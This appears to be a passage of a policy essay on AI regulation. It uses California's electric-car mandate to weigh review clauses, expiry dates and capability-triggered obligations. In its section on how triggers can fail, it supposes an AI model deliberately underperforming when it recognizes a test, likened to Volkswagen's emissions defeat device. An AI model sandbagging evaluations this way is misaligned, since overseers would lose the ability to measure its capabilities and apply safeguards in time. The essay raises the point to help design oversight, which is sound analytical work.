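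Electronics companies eventually supplied the missing technology, the lithium-ion battery, which they had developed for portable devices. The mandate was still in force and rewarded cars that used it. Capital & Main reports that Tesla earned more than $500 million by selling credits to other automakers. Zero-emission cars passed 10% of California's sales in 2021, eighteen years late. They reached 25% in 2023, when the state also met a goal of 1.5 million cars two years early, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026).

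The market still depends on politics. In 2025, after the federal government attacked California's authority, the board made its newest standards optional. Zero-emission cars' market share fell from 29.1% in the third quarter of that year (Daily Bruin, 2025) to 19.1% a year later (California Energy Commission, *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3*, 2026). The comparison exaggerates the decline, because buyers had rushed to use a federal tax credit before it ended in September 2025. In September 2026, a court blocked the latest federal attempt to override the state's standards (Dow, *Vehicle emissions fight score update*, 2026).

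### Why the California mandate could wait

McConnell, Leard and Kardos (2019), in *California's Evolving Zero Emission Vehicle Program*, give the mandate partial credit for encouraging the technology and bringing electric cars to market. It may not deserve most of the credit, since batteries would have improved without it. But it lasted long enough to be useful, partly because it required a result without prescribing the method. The Japanese institute, by contrast, had committed itself to one style of programming and could not easily switch when another worked better.

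The mandate was also cheap to keep, because a suspended quota costs the government almost nothing, whereas a laboratory needs salaries every year. Similarly, a government could keep a legal power to inspect AI companies in reserve until 2045 at little expense, though it would still have to pay for inspectors to practice regularly. Keeping a government AGI project going that long would cost much more.

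### When a named year passes

AI researchers have lost funding after disappointing their funders. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that AI had not delivered what its supporters promised, and the government stopped funding it at most universities. Funding returned ten years later, when Britain started a large computing program in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The US military also increased its AI spending in 1983 and cut it again in the late 1980s.

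People who warn about AI could face a similar reaction. Ord writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. At the time, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top experts peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Even if those probabilities were exactly right, someone who heard "2028" would have a 73% chance of concluding that Kokotajlo was wrong.

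Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027, because many news outlets reported the "AI 2027" scenario as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration. The risk has grown since then, because the AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, so an uneventful year would count against an actual forecast.

Budgets justified by a predicted date have the same weakness. A government institute that won its funding by warning of transformative AI in 2029 might lose it in 2030, fifteen years before the technology arrived. Its funding would be safer if its leaders gave a range of dates from the start and could also point to useful work on current models.

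Regulators can lose credibility too. One of Collantes and Sperling's interviewees said that California's board had to push automakers hard, but "not so hard that they lose their credibility or the rule disintegrates". The board kept enough credibility to try again, perhaps because its other rules had visibly made cars cleaner.

### Reviews, adjustable quotas and expiry dates

California's board promised in 1990 to review its mandate every two years. The promise made the mandate easier to adopt because General Motors objected less to a rule it could reopen. But the company's managers also expected to negotiate the quotas down, which gave them less reason to prepare. The fusion act required a panel of experts to report at least every three years. GAO found in 1983 that the Energy Department had put off creating the panel and that a management plan was 15 months overdue. A review clause should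 therefore specify what happens if nobody carries out the review. For example, it could require a spending program to stop.

Adjustable quotas prevent absurd results, but they can remove the pressure to improve. When the EPA expects producers to make less cellulosic fuel, it has to lower the quota, so the industry gets an easier target when it falls short. McConnell and colleagues would instead let automakers buy credits from the state at a fixed price, which would limit the cost without changing the target. This suits cars, because one more gasoline car does little harm, but it would be a poor way to enforce a limit on AI that could help someone start a pandemic.

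An expiry date forces legislators to decide again whether a law is worth keeping, but it does not guarantee that emergency powers will end. In 2001 Congress set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It made most of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the others several times before they lapsed in 2020.

A protective law might also expire just before people needed it. If an AI law passed in 2027 had to be renewed every five years, and each renewal had an 80% chance of passing, the law would have a 51% chance of still being in force in 2045. Those odds may be reasonable for a government power to take over AI companies, but they are too low for a duty to report accidents. Congress could let the power expire and make the duty permanent, with regular reviews.

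### Obligations triggered by capability

A law can also tie an obligation to what AI can do instead of to a year. It might, for example, require developers to guard their models against foreign spies once independent testers find that AI can carry out most AI research. The duty would begin when AI reached that level, whether in 2028 or 2043, and would cost developers nothing before then.

AI companies' safety frameworks already tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for several kinds of dangerous ability. A model rated "High" could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier to use, and a "Critical" one could create new ways. OpenAI tests its models against these levels and requires strong safeguards before releasing a "High" model and while developing a "Critical" one. Companies can also tighten safeguards when they are unsure how dangerous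 a model is, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their biological safeguards in 2025.

Triggers work best for measures that people can put in place quickly. If a secure data center takes two years to build, a trigger that comes six months before the danger is too late. A law could require construction to start at an earlier sign, such as AI doing half of AI research, and require developers to move in at a later one.

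Lawmakers could make compute thresholds easier to update, since a fixed number becomes outdated as training methods improve. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold for the most powerful models itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. The European method is faster, though it gives officials more power and makes the rules harder for companies to predict.

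*Radical Optionality*, an essay by the legal researchers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, builds on this idea of rules that can change as the evidence does. They argue that governments should prepare to regulate, rather than leave AI to the market or impose strict rules before anyone understands the risks. This preparation includes hiring experts, giving agencies flexible powers and collecting the information they would need to act. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protections, secure ways for allied governments to share information, the ability to test models before release, and voluntary standards for protecting model weights. They also want legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. Regulators would need most of these measures before they could use capability triggers.

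California's experience supports this approach. Its board had technical experts and could revise the mandate at a public meeting, without waiting for the legislature. The proposal assumes that transformative AI could plausibly arrive within about ten years, but testers and whistleblower laws would be useful even if it took twenty.

It is less convincing that almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth paying for, or that companies would bear only a negligible burden. Reporting rules tend to grow, and over twenty years they could become a heavy burden for small developers. Flexible powers could also tempt a government to regulate for reasons that have little to do with safety.

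### How triggers can fail

Officials can count electric cars, but they have no similarly simple way to measure whether AI can do most AI research. Suppose a law relies on a test that has a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a dangerous ability. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Requiring positive results from two independent tests would lower that chance to about 5%. But if each test detects a real danger 80% of the time, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A law could require one positive result to start an investigation and two to impose the most expensive obligations.

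AI may also cross a threshold without anyone noticing. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and users can find abilities that testers missed. A model might also perform badly on purpose when it recognizes a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Volkswagen sold these cars in the United States for about six years before regulators exposed the software in 2015, after researchers had measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI regulators would likewise need to see how models behave in ordinary use and inside companies.

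Whoever writes a trigger may rewrite or drop it once it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause. OpenAI's framework, as revised in 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's board removed its first quotas for electric cars two years before they would have taken effect, probably rightly, because the cars were not ready.

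A law could let regulators tighten a trigger immediately but require them to publish their reasons and wait a year before loosening it. California's automakers could have tolerated that wait in 1996, since the first quota was still two years away. An AI company that had just crossed a threshold would object much more strongly, because it could fall far behind its rivals in a year.
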